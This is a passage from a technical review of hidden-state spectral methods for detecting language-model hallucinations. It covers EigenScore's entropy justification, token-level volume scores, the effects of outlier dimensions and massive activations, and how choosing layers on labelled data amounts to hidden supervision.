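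Sharma and colleagues tested how much the learned directions matter by replacing them with random ones on those two datasets. The AUROC fell by only 0.02 to 0.05, to between 0.77 and 0.85. With random directions, a classifier trained on labelled answers still beat every method that had no labelled training answers by at least 0.12, which suggests that LOTUS's performance depends far more on its labels than on its choice of directions.

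## Why spread and volume might track uncertainty

EigenScore, the Hidden Score and the D-Score all treat a wider spread of hidden states as a sign of error. The usual justification for EigenScore is that a log-determinant measures entropy. That argument holds only loosely for ten sampled answers and does not apply to the tokens of a single text, for which researchers have proposed two other explanations.

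### The Gaussian entropy argument

Differential entropy extends entropy from a list of outcomes to a continuous density $f$:

$$h = -\int f(x)\log f(x)\,dx$$

It is low when the density concentrates in a small region, and it can be negative. For a Gaussian vector with $d$ coordinates, mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$,

$$-\log f(x) = \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \frac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

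The entropy is the average of this expression. The first two terms do not depend on $x$. The product in the last term is a sum of $d$ squared standardised coordinates, each with an average of 1, so the term averages $d/2$. This gives

$$h = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \frac{d}{2}(\log 2\pi + 1)$$

With $d$ fixed, ranking questions by log-determinant is the same as ranking them by entropy. Chen and colleagues apply the formula to the hidden states of sampled answers and conclude that EigenScore represents their differential entropy.

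The formula gives the exact entropy only for a Gaussian distribution. For any other distribution with the same covariance, it gives an upper limit, which can be far too high. Suppose the hidden states had one coordinate and the answers fell into two tight, equally common groups, 20 within-group standard deviations apart. The true entropy would be higher than for a single group by log 2, or 0.69, which is also the semantic entropy of an even split between two meanings. The Gaussian formula gives an increase of 2.31. If the groups were twice as far apart, the true increase would still be 0.69, but the formula would give 3.00. When answers have a few distinct meanings, the log-determinant therefore depends heavily on how far apart their hidden states are.

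The argument also needs enough samples to estimate the covariance. *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix* (Cai, Liang and Zhou, 2013) shows that for Gaussian data, with $n+1$ samples in $p$ dimensions and $p$ no larger than $n$, no method can guarantee a mean squared error below $2p/n$ for the log-determinant. The error therefore vanishes only if the number of samples grows much faster than the dimension. When $p$ exceeds $n$, it does not vanish even if the covariance is an unknown multiple of the identity matrix. The log-determinant is a sum over all dimensions, so the average error per dimension can still be small if the covariance has such a simple structure.

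A more basic problem with EigenScore is that the covariance matrix of its ten vectors is singular. Once centred on their average, the vectors span at most nine dimensions, so in Llama 2-7B's 4,096-dimensional space at least 4,087 of the matrix's eigenvalues are zero. Its determinant is therefore 0, and the formula gives an entropy of minus infinity.

EigenScore avoids this result by adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to each eigenvalue. It also uses a matrix with one row per answer instead of one per coordinate, which makes no difference to the ranking. If the columns of $Z$ are the $K$ centred vectors, then

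$$\log\det(ZZ^\top + \varepsilon I_d) = \log\det(Z^\top Z + \varepsilon I_K) + (d-K)\log\varepsilon$$

The last term is the same for every question, so apart from constant factors, EigenScore is the log-determinant after adding Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction. The size of that noise determines how large a difference between answers must be to noticeably affect the score.

Suppose that ten answers to question A take two very different forms, while ten answers to question B take four nearly identical forms. Leave out the largest eigenvalue, which mostly reflects what the answers share. Before the constant is added, let the other nine be 1 and eight zeros for A, and three copies of 0.01 and six zeros for B. Their contributions to EigenScore, in base-10 logarithms, are:

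| Added constant | A: two distant forms | B: four close forms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| 0.001 | −2.40 | −2.39 |
| 0.000001 | −4.80 | −4.20 |

A appears more uncertain with the largest constant, B appears more uncertain with the smallest, and the two are almost tied with the 0.001 that Chen and colleagues chose. The entropy argument gives no reason to prefer one constant over another.

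Finally, the formula requires centring over the answers, because entropy does not depend on a distribution's location. EigenScore's matrix is centred over coordinates instead, so it is not the covariance in the derivation, although this difference has little effect on the score.

EigenScore can still be useful as a measure of disagreement among answers, even if it isn't interpreted as entropy. But the Gaussian formula does not show that it is better than other measures of spread. This is consistent with the tiny differences Wang and colleagues found between EigenScore and effective rank.

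### From ten answers to one text

Ten sampled answers are at least draws from the model's distribution of answers to a question, unlike the tokens of a single text. The model computes the same hidden states every time it processes a given text, so their spread doesn't measure variation among things the model might have said.

Sriramanan and colleagues justify the Hidden Score differently. They observe that a model that hallucinates in one sample often produces the truthful version in others. They infer that the model has the relevant knowledge and that its internal states will react to false content in a text. This is a reason to look for a difference between true and false texts, but experiments are needed to determine which have the larger volume.

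Wang and colleagues also looked for uncertainty inside a single answer. They computed the effective rank of the internal representations over every three consecutive layers and averaged the results. The average was around 1.9 for almost every answer, and its AUROC was about 0.57. The same formula applied across ten answers from the same model had an average AUROC of 0.764.

To explain the failure, they split the variance of a hidden state $h$ into two parts, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters:

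$$\operatorname{Var}(h) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\operatorname{Var}(h\mid\theta)] + \operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[h\mid\theta])$$

The first part of the uncertainty comes from random sampling with fixed parameters. The second comes from disagreement among the sets of parameters that fit the training data, and represents the model's lack of knowledge. Wang and colleagues argue that sampling noise builds up as the model writes and hides the second part, so several answers are needed to reveal it. However, sampling ten answers from one trained model keeps the parameters fixed, so it measures only the first part, which the argument treats as noise. A simpler explanation for needing several answers is that a single answer contains no information about how the others would have differed.

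Some evidence links the spread of tokens to a different kind of uncertainty. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) studied 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each with four models. At each layer they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the tokens' hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary. Their main estimator compares the distances from a token to its second and fourth nearest neighbours. The fourth neighbour is typically about 1.41 times as far away as the second in two dimensions, but only about 1.07 times as far in ten.

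The intrinsic dimension correlated strongly with the text's average surprisal, the mean negative log-probability of its tokens. Viswanathan and colleagues explain this through the last layer, where a linear map turns each final hidden state into next-token scores. They show in simplified cases that if those scores vary in more dimensions, the resulting probabilities tend to have higher entropy. This explanation doesn't directly cover the early layers, where the correlation already appears.

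Surprisal differs from falsehood because a true statement can be surprising and a common misconception can be predictable. Perplexity also measures surprisal directly, without requiring hidden states.

Viswanathan and colleagues also found that shuffling a text's tokens raised the intrinsic dimension within that text. Earlier work, which measured the dimension across many texts using only the last token of each, found that shuffling lowered it. The spread within a text and the spread between texts can therefore move in opposite directions, so EigenScore's results are not evidence for the Hidden Score.

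### Extra directions or lost structure

The D-Score is based on the idea that hidden states may spread more widely when a claim is false because the model's evidence against the claim adds directions to them. Raimondi and colleagues apply this explanation only to errors that an ideal probe, with access to everything the model computes, would rate as unlikely to be supported. They expect the probability of such an error to rise, or at least not fall, as the D-Score increases. They also note that the evidence might change only the lengths of the hidden states, and the D-Score would then miss it.

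*EigenTrack* gives nearly the opposite explanation. Factual text should produce hidden states that vary mostly along a few strong directions, while in hallucinated text this structure weakens and the states come to resemble random noise. The comparison relies on random matrix theory. If a data matrix has $N$ rows and $d$ columns of independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the nonzero eigenvalues of its covariance fall between

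$$\lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{d/N}\right)^2$$

when both dimensions are large. The distribution between these edges is called the Marchenko–Pastur law. For 50 tokens, 4,096 coordinates and a variance of 1, the 50 nonzero eigenvalues would lie between about 65 and 101. They are fairly equal because random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular and have similar lengths.

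A real pattern in the data adds an eigenvalue above the upper edge only if it is strong enough. Ettori's (2026) thesis, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, gives the threshold as a variance of $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{d/N})$ along the pattern's direction. In this example, that is about ten times the noise variance. Eigenvalues cannot distinguish a weaker pattern from noise.

Both explanations predict a higher value for most of the scores in use. The following table uses invented eigenvalues for a six-token text.

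| | Eigenvalues | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy | D-Score, $\tau=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported text | 60, 20, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.25 | 1.23 | 2 |
| Extra direction | 60, 20, 20, 5, 5, 5 | 2.49 | 1.36 | 3 |
| Lost structure | 30, 20, 15, 12, 12, 11 | 2.75 | 1.72 | 6 |

A working detector therefore does not show whether the cause is an extra direction or lost structure, but the whole spectrum could. If there is an extra direction, it joins the strongest directions, which stay strong, and the spectrum moves further from noise. If structure is lost, the largest eigenvalue shrinks relative to the rest and the spectrum moves closer to noise.

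The explanations also differ over which texts should score high. The first depends on a conflict between the claim and the model's knowledge, so it predicts no change for a false claim about a subject the model knows nothing about. The second predicts a flatter spectrum whenever the model cannot represent the text coherently, which could include true statements about unfamiliar subjects.

The measurements in *EigenTrack* do not fully fit either explanation. Over 80 generation steps with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, hallucinated sequences had higher spectral entropy than factual ones, and their spectra were closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law, as the hypothesis predicts. But their median and leading eigenvalues were also larger, and Ettori interprets large leading eigenvalues as a sign of structure. The hidden-state vectors may have had larger norms, which would raise all the eigenvalues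 together. Entropy depends only on the eigenvalues' relative sizes, so its rise could have a separate cause.

The thesis contains both explanations. It describes hidden states as losing their correlations during hallucination, but elsewhere says that contexts that induce hallucination produce correlated changes along a few directions. It also argues that noise is a suitable baseline because the model normalises its activations at every layer. However, the Marchenko–Pastur law requires a vector's coordinates to be independent of one another and of the previous token's, and normalisation fixes only their mean and variance.

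The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from it about false statements. Each model received a passage with either its matching question or an unrelated one written by another model. Answers to the matching question counted as factual and answers to the unrelated one as hallucinated, and a judge model checked them. The two classes therefore differ in whether the question fits the passage, so a detector could learn to recognise the mismatch.

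The detector is also trained, using a recurrent network that learns from labels how to combine 22 spectral features. When the best type of network used only three features, its AUROC across seven models ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 with the best combination and from 0.64 to 0.74 with the worst. The best combinations included the leading eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the distance from the noise spectrum. These features were informative in this experiment, but the network could learn to treat a high value of each as a sign of either hallucination or correctness, so its success does not confirm that hallucinated text drifts towards noise. In Khazem's Free-Energy Signatures, correct answers to factual questions were closer to the random-matrix benchmark than incorrect ones.

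### A controlled test of what the scores detect

Yeats and colleagues controlled the texts more closely in their test of templated answers, where each response repeats the prompt's question and gives a number. They wrote 550 correct prompt-response pairs: 400 multiplications of integers from 40 to 59, 70 questions about the years of historical events, and 80 requests to count how often a word appears in a sequence. They then altered the pairs in five ways, at three levels of severity, and ran Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on the results.

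The simplest alteration changes only the number. Multiplication errors are at most 9 at the first level, 10 to 99 at the second and 100 to 999 at the third. Years are wrong by up to 50, and counts by 1, 2 or 3. The AUROCs below are for the largest errors and use the best of the 32 layers for each score.

| Subject | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
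| History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| All three mixed | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The Hidden Score reached an AUROC of 0.88 on even the smallest multiplication errors, so its success there does not depend on the answers being absurd. For the largest errors, the best layer was 30 or 31 for multiplication, near the output, and 16 for history.

Results on the mixed set are worse than on multiplication or history because the scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Suppose a score ranks every wrong answer above every right one within each of three equally common subjects, but the subjects' ranges do not overlap. A wrong answer from the lowest-scoring subject then ranks below the right answers from the other two, and the AUROC falls from 1.0 within each subject to 0.67 across all three. Yeats and colleagues note that hidden-state lengths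 vary much more on counting than on multiplication, and suggest that the Attention Score is least affected by mixing because attention weights always add up to 1.

The other four alterations change more than the number. The table gives results for the mixed set at the highest severity.

| Alteration | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks a question from another subject | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
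| Response repeated four times with different numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Response cut off after 70% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| "Not" inserted before the number | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Yeats and colleagues conclude that different scores detect different kinds of hallucination, with the Hidden Score and Attention Score responding to irrelevance and matrix entropy to incoherence. Repetition may explain the Hidden Score's results on both kinds, since repeated tokens probably add little volume. In an unaltered pair, the response repeats the prompt's question word for word. When the prompt contains a different question, that repetition disappears and the score rises. The "incoherent" texts contain even more repetition than the unaltered ones, which lowers the score. If so, the Hidden Score measures how repetitive the text is, whether or not the model detects anything wrong with it. Testing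 with a template that does not quote the question would help separate the effect of repetition from any such detection.

The remaining alterations are also hard to interpret. Cutting off a response changes its length and removes the number. Yeats and colleagues describe the last row as a test of low confidence, and its milder levels insert "probably" or "maybe". But inserting "not" before a correct number makes the statement false. It also adds the same word to every altered text, so a score might detect only that word.

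The changed numbers are the best evidence that token spread can respond to falsehood, because only they leave the rest of the text intact. Even there, the result depends on how probable the number is under the model. Llama did not write these answers, and randomly changing a product usually gives a number to which the model would assign low probability. Yeats and colleagues argue that Llama's hidden states on these answers are still a reasonable substitute for those of natural hallucinations, since the model cannot detect that it did not write the text. But a model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, so it may assign much higher probability to its own errors than to inserted ones.

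### Comparing an answer with altered versions of itself

To remove the differences between subjects, Yeats and colleagues compare each response with altered copies of itself. They find the number in the response, add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to it in turn, and run the model on all six copies. If $f$ is the original text's score, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the copies' scores, the normalised score is

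$$f^* = \frac{f-\mu}{s}$$

Suppose the original scores 2.00 and the copies score 2.10, 2.12, 2.15, 2.15, 2.18 and 2.20. The copies have a mean of 2.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.034, so $f^*$ is about −4.5. A strongly negative value suggests that the original number is right, because every change to it increases the spread. If the original is wrong, its score should be close to those of its copies, and $f^*$ should be near 0. Anything the subject adds equally to all seven scores cancels out.

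On the mixed set with the smallest errors, normalisation raised the AUROC of the Hidden Score from 0.56 to 0.96, matrix entropy to 0.96, and the Attention Score from 0.55 to 0.89. This suggests that the unnormalised scores carried information about the number, but differences between subjects had hidden it.

The smallest errors are a favourable case, though, because changing a wrong number by 1, 2 or 5 can restore the right one. All the counting errors at this level are exactly 1, so one of the six copies is always correct. If the errors in the other two subjects are spread evenly over their ranges, about two-thirds of the mixed set has a correct copy. The correct copy lowers the average, which makes the wrong original look worse by comparison. This cannot explain the whole effect, because the normalised Hidden Score also separates larger errors well in the later layers.

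The method requires seven runs of the model instead of one, and someone must locate the exact words to check and replace them with plausible alternatives. That is easy for a number in a template, but a paragraph may contain a dozen claims, and names and causes of death have no obvious equivalent of adding 2. Yeats and colleagues suggest that a second language model could locate the answer. They do not compare the method with the simplest alternative, checking whether the model gives the original number a higher probability than the altered ones. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the geometry adds any information beyond the probabilities.

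### When the model is confidently wrong

Wang and colleagues point out that hallucinations can occur when uncertainty is low, for example because the model's knowledge is outdated or systematically wrong. None of the explanations for why spread should track error predicts that spread will rise in these cases. If a model repeats the same false answer ten times, EigenScore is as low as it would be for a repeated true answer. The extra-directions explanation applies only when the model has evidence against the claim, and here it has none. There is also no reason to expect the hidden states to lose their structure, because the false statement is ordinary, familiar text to the model.

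Normalisation can make such an error look right. Suppose a model has learned that a 1945 event took place in 1947, and it outputs 1947. One of the altered copies subtracts 2 and restores the true date. If the spread depends on the probability the model assigns to a statement, the false statement will have the lowest score of the seven and pass as correct. If the original statement gave the true date instead, adding 2 would lower the score, and the method might flag the true statement as an error.

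## Outlier dimensions and anisotropy

A few values in a model's hidden states are far larger than the rest, whether or not the text is true. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are large at most tokens. A massive activation is an enormous value at one or a few tokens, often the first, and it barely changes with the input. Both can change a determinant or an eigenvalue without carrying any information about the answer.

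### How large they are

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. In one Llama 2-7B example, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. This model's massive activations lie in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. They appear in layer 2 and last until about layer 30 of 32. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting four of them to zero ruined the model's predictions, but replacing them with their average values changed almost nothing, so the model needs them as constants.

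Outlier dimensions are less extreme than massive activations. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, looked for them in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its typical value over 50,000 inputs ranked in the top 1% of all magnitudes. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates, averaging 9 to 29 standard deviations above the mean magnitude. The last layers contained no massive activations. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions make frequent words such as "the" more likely.

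The two phenomena can occur in the same coordinate, though Sun, Chen and colleagues found no overlap in Llama 2-7B and 13B. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports one coordinate in Qwen3-235B that exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens.

### Where they come from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early feed-forward networks, which strongly amplify any input that points in a particular direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same transformation to it in every text and turns it towards that direction. In seven models, at least 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first. The large values persist until a network near the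 end of the model adds values of the opposite sign. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input coordinate of the amplifying network controls whether a token develops massive activations.

The coordinates that carry massive activations vary with the random seed used in training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds and found no overlap among their top three coordinates. A list of coordinates to remove from a score is therefore valid for only one model. Training settings also affect how large the activations become. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose massive activations reached 3,818 with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and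 12,275 without it.

Outlier dimensions seem to depend on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and higher when some are extreme. GPT-2 models trained with Adam, the usual optimiser, had a kurtosis of 140, compared with about 3 for plain gradient descent. Gradient descent also produced the worst language model, so that comparison alone is weak evidence. But a variant of Adam that tracks gradients in rotated coordinates removed the outliers without hurting performance.

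Qiu and colleagues propose that outlier dimensions help control the scale of a hidden state's other coordinates. Most layers first divide a hidden state by its overall size, so one large coordinate shrinks all the others. When the researchers added a learned gate to do this rescaling, the outliers shrank even with Adam. Adam therefore makes outlier dimensions more likely but not inevitable.

### Whether newer models still have them

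Some newer designs largely remove massive activations, but outlier dimensions are more persistent. Qwen3-Next has a gate on its attention output, and Qiu and colleagues found that the model's largest activation is only 38.5. One of its coordinates still stands out at every token. DeepSeek-V3 has both massive activations and outlier dimensions. In a 24-billion-parameter test model, an extra gate after normalisation suppressed the outlier dimensions too, and benchmark results improved.

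The evidence on other designs conflicts. Qiu and colleagues report no massive activations in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, but Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues believe it still relies on them at the first token (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025). Attention residuals, which replace the plain sum over layers with a weighted selection, cut the largest value from 97.9 to 38.9 in the small models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). However, *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that they made outliers larger in Llama 3.2-1B. Most published results for spectral scores come from Llama 2, Llama 3 and similar models, which have both phenomena, so anyone applying a score to a new model should measure its hidden states first.

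### The effect of a shared offset

Hidden states are anisotropic when they cluster around a common direction instead of spreading evenly. An outlier dimension with a similar value at every token causes this by adding nearly the same offset to every hidden state.

Suppose token $i$ has the hidden state

$$h_i = c\,u + s\,z_i$$

where $u$ is a direction that all tokens share and $z_i$ is the token's own. Let all these directions have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other, which is nearly true of random vectors in thousands of dimensions. The offset then has size $c$ and the independent variation has size $s$. Two different tokens have the inner product $c^2$, and each token has the squared length $c^2 + s^2$, so the Gram matrix of $m$ tokens is

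$$G = s^2 I + c^2\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The matrix determinant lemma says that $\det(A + vv^\top) = \det(A)\,(1 + v^\top A^{-1} v)$. With $A = s^2 I$ and $v = c\mathbf{1}$, this gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\ln\det G = 2\ln s + \frac{1}{m}\ln\left(1 + \frac{m c^2}{s^2}\right)$$

The last term is what the offset adds to the Hidden Score, and it depends on the text only through the number of tokens. With $c/s = 100$, it is 2.16 for 5 tokens and 0.26 for 50, so the offset makes short texts look more suspicious than long ones. The gap of 1.90 is larger than the 1.39 added by doubling the norm of every hidden state.

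Matrix entropy, by contrast, falls towards zero as $c$ grows. The Gram matrix has one eigenvalue of $s^2 + mc^2$ and $m-1$ eigenvalues of $s^2$, so the first eigenvalue makes up nearly all of their sum when $c$ is large.

| $c/s$ | Average cosine between tokens | Added to Hidden Score, 5 / 50 tokens | Matrix entropy, 5 / 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 1.61 / 3.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.21 / 0.06 | 1.49 / 3.40 |
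| 3 | 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.12 | 0.39 / 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 2.16 / 0.26 | 0.001 / 0.001 |

A ratio of 100 is extreme. Judging from Macocco and colleagues' figures for Llama 3-8B, outlier dimensions make up very roughly a quarter of a last-layer state's squared length. If those dimensions had constant values, $c/s$ would be about 0.6. The Hidden Score also counts the prompt's tokens, so real texts are rarely as short as 5 tokens. Even at a ratio of 100, going from 200 to 400 tokens lowers the added term only from 0.07 to 0.04. This drop could still matter if the difference between true and false texts is just as small.

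The D-Score counts the singular values that are close enough to the largest, and the offset raises the largest. In this model, the largest is $\sqrt{1 + mc^2/s^2}$ times the others. With $c/s = 0.6$, this ratio is 1.7 for 5 tokens and 4.4 for 50, so at a cut-off of $\tau = 2$ the D-Score is 5 for the short text and 1 for the long one. The score's insensitivity to overall scale does not prevent this, because the offset raises only one singular value.

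EigenScore is less vulnerable because it always compares the same number of vectors, so answer length doesn't enter its formula. A constant offset goes almost entirely into the largest of ten eigenvalues, which has a tenth of the weight. HIDE uses differences between hidden states and HaloScope subtracts the average vector, so the offset cancels in both.

### The effect of one massive token

A massive activation makes one hidden state extremely long and leaves the others unchanged. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's state and $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix satisfies

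$$\lambda_1 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other states align with the first. The proof projects every state onto the first token's direction. The squared projections add up to $M + \alpha R$, and $\lambda_1$ is the highest total that any direction can give. The largest eigenvalue's share of the total is therefore at least $(M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$, which approaches 1 as $M$ grows, even if all the states are perpendicular.

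Researchers often use that share to measure anisotropy. In layers with massive activations, a share near 1 may come from a single long vector, even if the other tokens' vectors don't point in similar directions.

Suppose the first token's state has 100 times the norm of the others and all the states are perpendicular. With 50 tokens, the matrix entropy is 0.05, compared with 3.91 if all the states had the same norm. With 200 tokens it is 0.20, so the collapsed entropy is almost proportional to the number of tokens. A collapsed score can still separate two classes, but it may do so because their texts differ in length. This could have contributed to the perfect result that Yeats and colleagues obtained with matrix entropy on responses repeated several times, since those texts were also longer.

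Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause directly in Llama 3-8B by removing the first feed-forward network's contribution to the first token. This kept that token's state within twice the length of the others, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 on the paper's scale instead of falling to 0.02. They did not test hallucination detection.

The Hidden Score is more robust. Making one of $m$ perpendicular states 100 times as long adds $\ln(10{,}000)/m$ to it, which is 1.84 for 5 tokens and 0.18 for 50. This is another length effect, but the terms for the other tokens do not change. The D-Score is affected more. The largest singular value is at least 100 times every other, so the score is 1 for every text unless $\tau$ is at least 100. Raimondi and colleagues chose the best layer and $\tau$, which would tend to rule out such settings.

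Punctuation and line breaks can also change the spectrum. In Llama 2-7B, a text with no full stop or newline has only two massive activations instead of four. Having several tokens with massive activations does not restore the entropy, because their hidden states point in nearly the same direction, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues found.

### Remedies

| Remedy | Shared offset | Massive first token | Test on a hallucination score |
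|---|---|---|---|
| Centre each vector over its own coordinates | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hidden Score: no noticeable difference |
| Subtract the average over tokens | Removed | Leaks into other tokens | None reported |
| Scale each token's state to length 1 | Remains | Becomes an ordinary length | None reported |
| Compare with altered copies of the text | Largely cancels | Largely cancels | Hidden Score: AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 |
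| Drop the first token from the matrix | Remains | Removed | None reported |
| Remove the top components | Removed | Removed | None reported |
| Feature clipping | Mostly remains | Remains in the middle layer | EigenScore: AUROC from 0.793 to 0.804 |

Centring can mean subtracting from each vector the mean of its own coordinates, as EigenScore does, or subtracting the average vector over tokens. If the offset lies in one coordinate out of 4,096, the first method removes only 1/4,096 of its squared length, which may be why it made no difference to the Hidden Score in Sriramanan and colleagues' tests. The second method removes the offset, but the centred states then add up to zero, so the determinant is 0 and the Hidden Score cannot be computed without a floor. A massive token also distorts the average. If its vector is 100 times as long as each of the other 49, subtracting the average gives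 each of those a new offset of twice its own length.

Scaling every hidden state to length 1 prevents a token with a very large norm from dominating the others, but it doesn't change the angles between tokens. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum, as matrix entropy does, is weaker because it rescales the whole matrix and leaves that token's share of the total unchanged.

Yeats and colleagues compare the original text with altered copies, which also cancels the length term if the copies have the same number of tokens. They do not measure how much of their gain came from outliers.

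Excluding the first token from the score is simple, provided it stays in the model's input, but this does not address massive activations at full stops or newlines. Removing the top components addresses both phenomena but may discard useful information, since HaloScope uses exactly those directions to detect false answers. The case for both remedies is based on the algebra and on measurements of entropy.

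### Feature clipping

Chen and colleagues clip extreme hidden-state values so that a model is less likely to repeat the same overconfident false answer in every sample. They store the penultimate-layer hidden states of 3,000 recent tokens. For each coordinate, they set limits that exclude the top and bottom 0.2% of the stored values, about six at each end. While the model generates, they replace any value beyond a limit with that limit.

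The table shows AUROC on CoQA with LLaMA-7B, with labels based on sentence similarity.

| Method | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.687 | 0.700 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| EigenScore | 0.793 | 0.804 |

Clipping also helped all three methods in the other three combinations of model and dataset, by 0.006 to 0.014. These small gains probably come from changes in the sampled answers rather than better geometry. EigenScore uses middle-layer states, which clipping a later layer cannot change for a given text. Lexical similarity uses no hidden states, yet it gained more than EigenScore on CoQA. With clipping applied to both methods, EigenScore's lead on CoQA is 0.038, smaller than the 0.056 in Chen and colleagues' main comparison.

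Clipping does little about outlier dimensions because each coordinate has its own limits. If a coordinate usually lies between 95 and 105, its limits will be close to those values, and clipping will leave the offset in place. A single limit for all coordinates would remove the offset but could damage the model. Training failed when Qiu and colleagues capped all values at 100 throughout it, and a cap of 1,000 made the model slightly worse.

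Clipping was meant to expose errors that the model repeats in every sample, but Chen and colleagues' ablation does not report results for those errors separately. The higher AUROCs therefore don't show whether clipping helps with them.

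## Choices of layer, token and sign as hidden supervision

Using a formula as a detector requires choosing which layer and tokens to apply it to, and whether a high or a low value suggests a hallucination. If researchers try the options on labelled answers and keep whichever works best, the detector depends on labels even though it has no trained parameters. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors and their benchmarks, treats supervision as a matter of degree. For example, sampling methods may need no training, but uncertainty scores typically need a calibrated threshold.

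Researchers need labeled answers to choose the layer, token or sign that best detects hallucinations. If they then test the score on those same answers instead of a separate set, the AUROC they report is also likely to be too high.

### What each method leaves open

| Method | Choices besides the formula | Basis for the reported choice |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | Layer, token | Middle layer and last token for every model and dataset |
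| Hidden Score, Attention Score | Layer | Best of all layers on the test data |
| D-Score | Layer, cut-off $\tau$, decision threshold | Best-performing layer; $\tau$ not stated |
| HaloScope | Layer, number of directions, cut-off | 100 labelled validation questions |
| TOHA | Up to ten heads | 100 labelled answers, separate from the test data |
| TOHA with copying heads | Four heads | Copying behaviour, an idea that came from heads chosen with labels |
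| Free-Energy Signatures, label-free version | Sign | Set for each task, which takes labelled answers |

Du and colleagues did not use HaloScope's validation set for every choice. They compared several points within a layer from which to take the output, and found that the output of the whole block worked best for Llama and the feedforward output for OPT. They used these locations in their main results. The AUROCs there are identical to those in the comparison, so the choice seems to rest on test performance. With the whole-block output, HaloScope's AUROC for OPT-6.7B would fall from 0.732 to 0.690 on TruthfulQA and from 0.810 to 0.757 on TyDiQA-GP. On TyDiQA-GP, that would cut its lead over SelfCheckGPT from 0.057 to 0.004.

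### How much the choices matter

Chen and colleagues varied the layer for EigenScore on CoQA with LLaMA-7B. Shallow layers and the final ones did much worse than layers near the middle. The last token also did better than an average over all tokens, but they took the last token from the middle layer and the average from the last layer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of token and layer. The OpenHalDet benchmark uses the weaker combination, the last-layer average, by default, so its results may understate how well EigenScore can perform.

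CoQA is also one of the main test sets in *INSIDE*, so the ablation is not independent evidence for choosing the middle layer. But the risk of bias is small because Chen and colleagues used the same rule for three models and four datasets.

No single layer works best for every subject. In Yeats and colleagues' tests, the Hidden Score detected the largest errors best at layer 30 for multiplication but at layer 16 for history. For counting, its best layer moved from 30 to 14 as the errors grew, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.53, so the shift may be noise.

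The best layer for the Attention Score also varies with the model, the type of hallucination and the metric. On FAVA, Sriramanan and colleagues report that the best layer was 21 for Llama 2-7B, 19 for Vicuna-7B and 23 for Llama 3-8B. For unverifiable claims alone, it was layer 5 for Llama 2-7B. With Llama 2-7B on FAVA, layer 21 had the highest AUROC, but layer 19, whose AUROC was slightly lower, caught 23% of hallucinated passages at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 15% for layer 21.

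A rule that finds a good layer without labels would solve much of this problem. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained a small classifier on each layer's hidden states for several models and datasets. The best layer was always an intermediate one, but its position varied substantially. They tried several rules for predicting it, such as choosing the layer with the highest effective rank, the highest intrinsic dimension or the straightest path from token to token, but none worked consistently.

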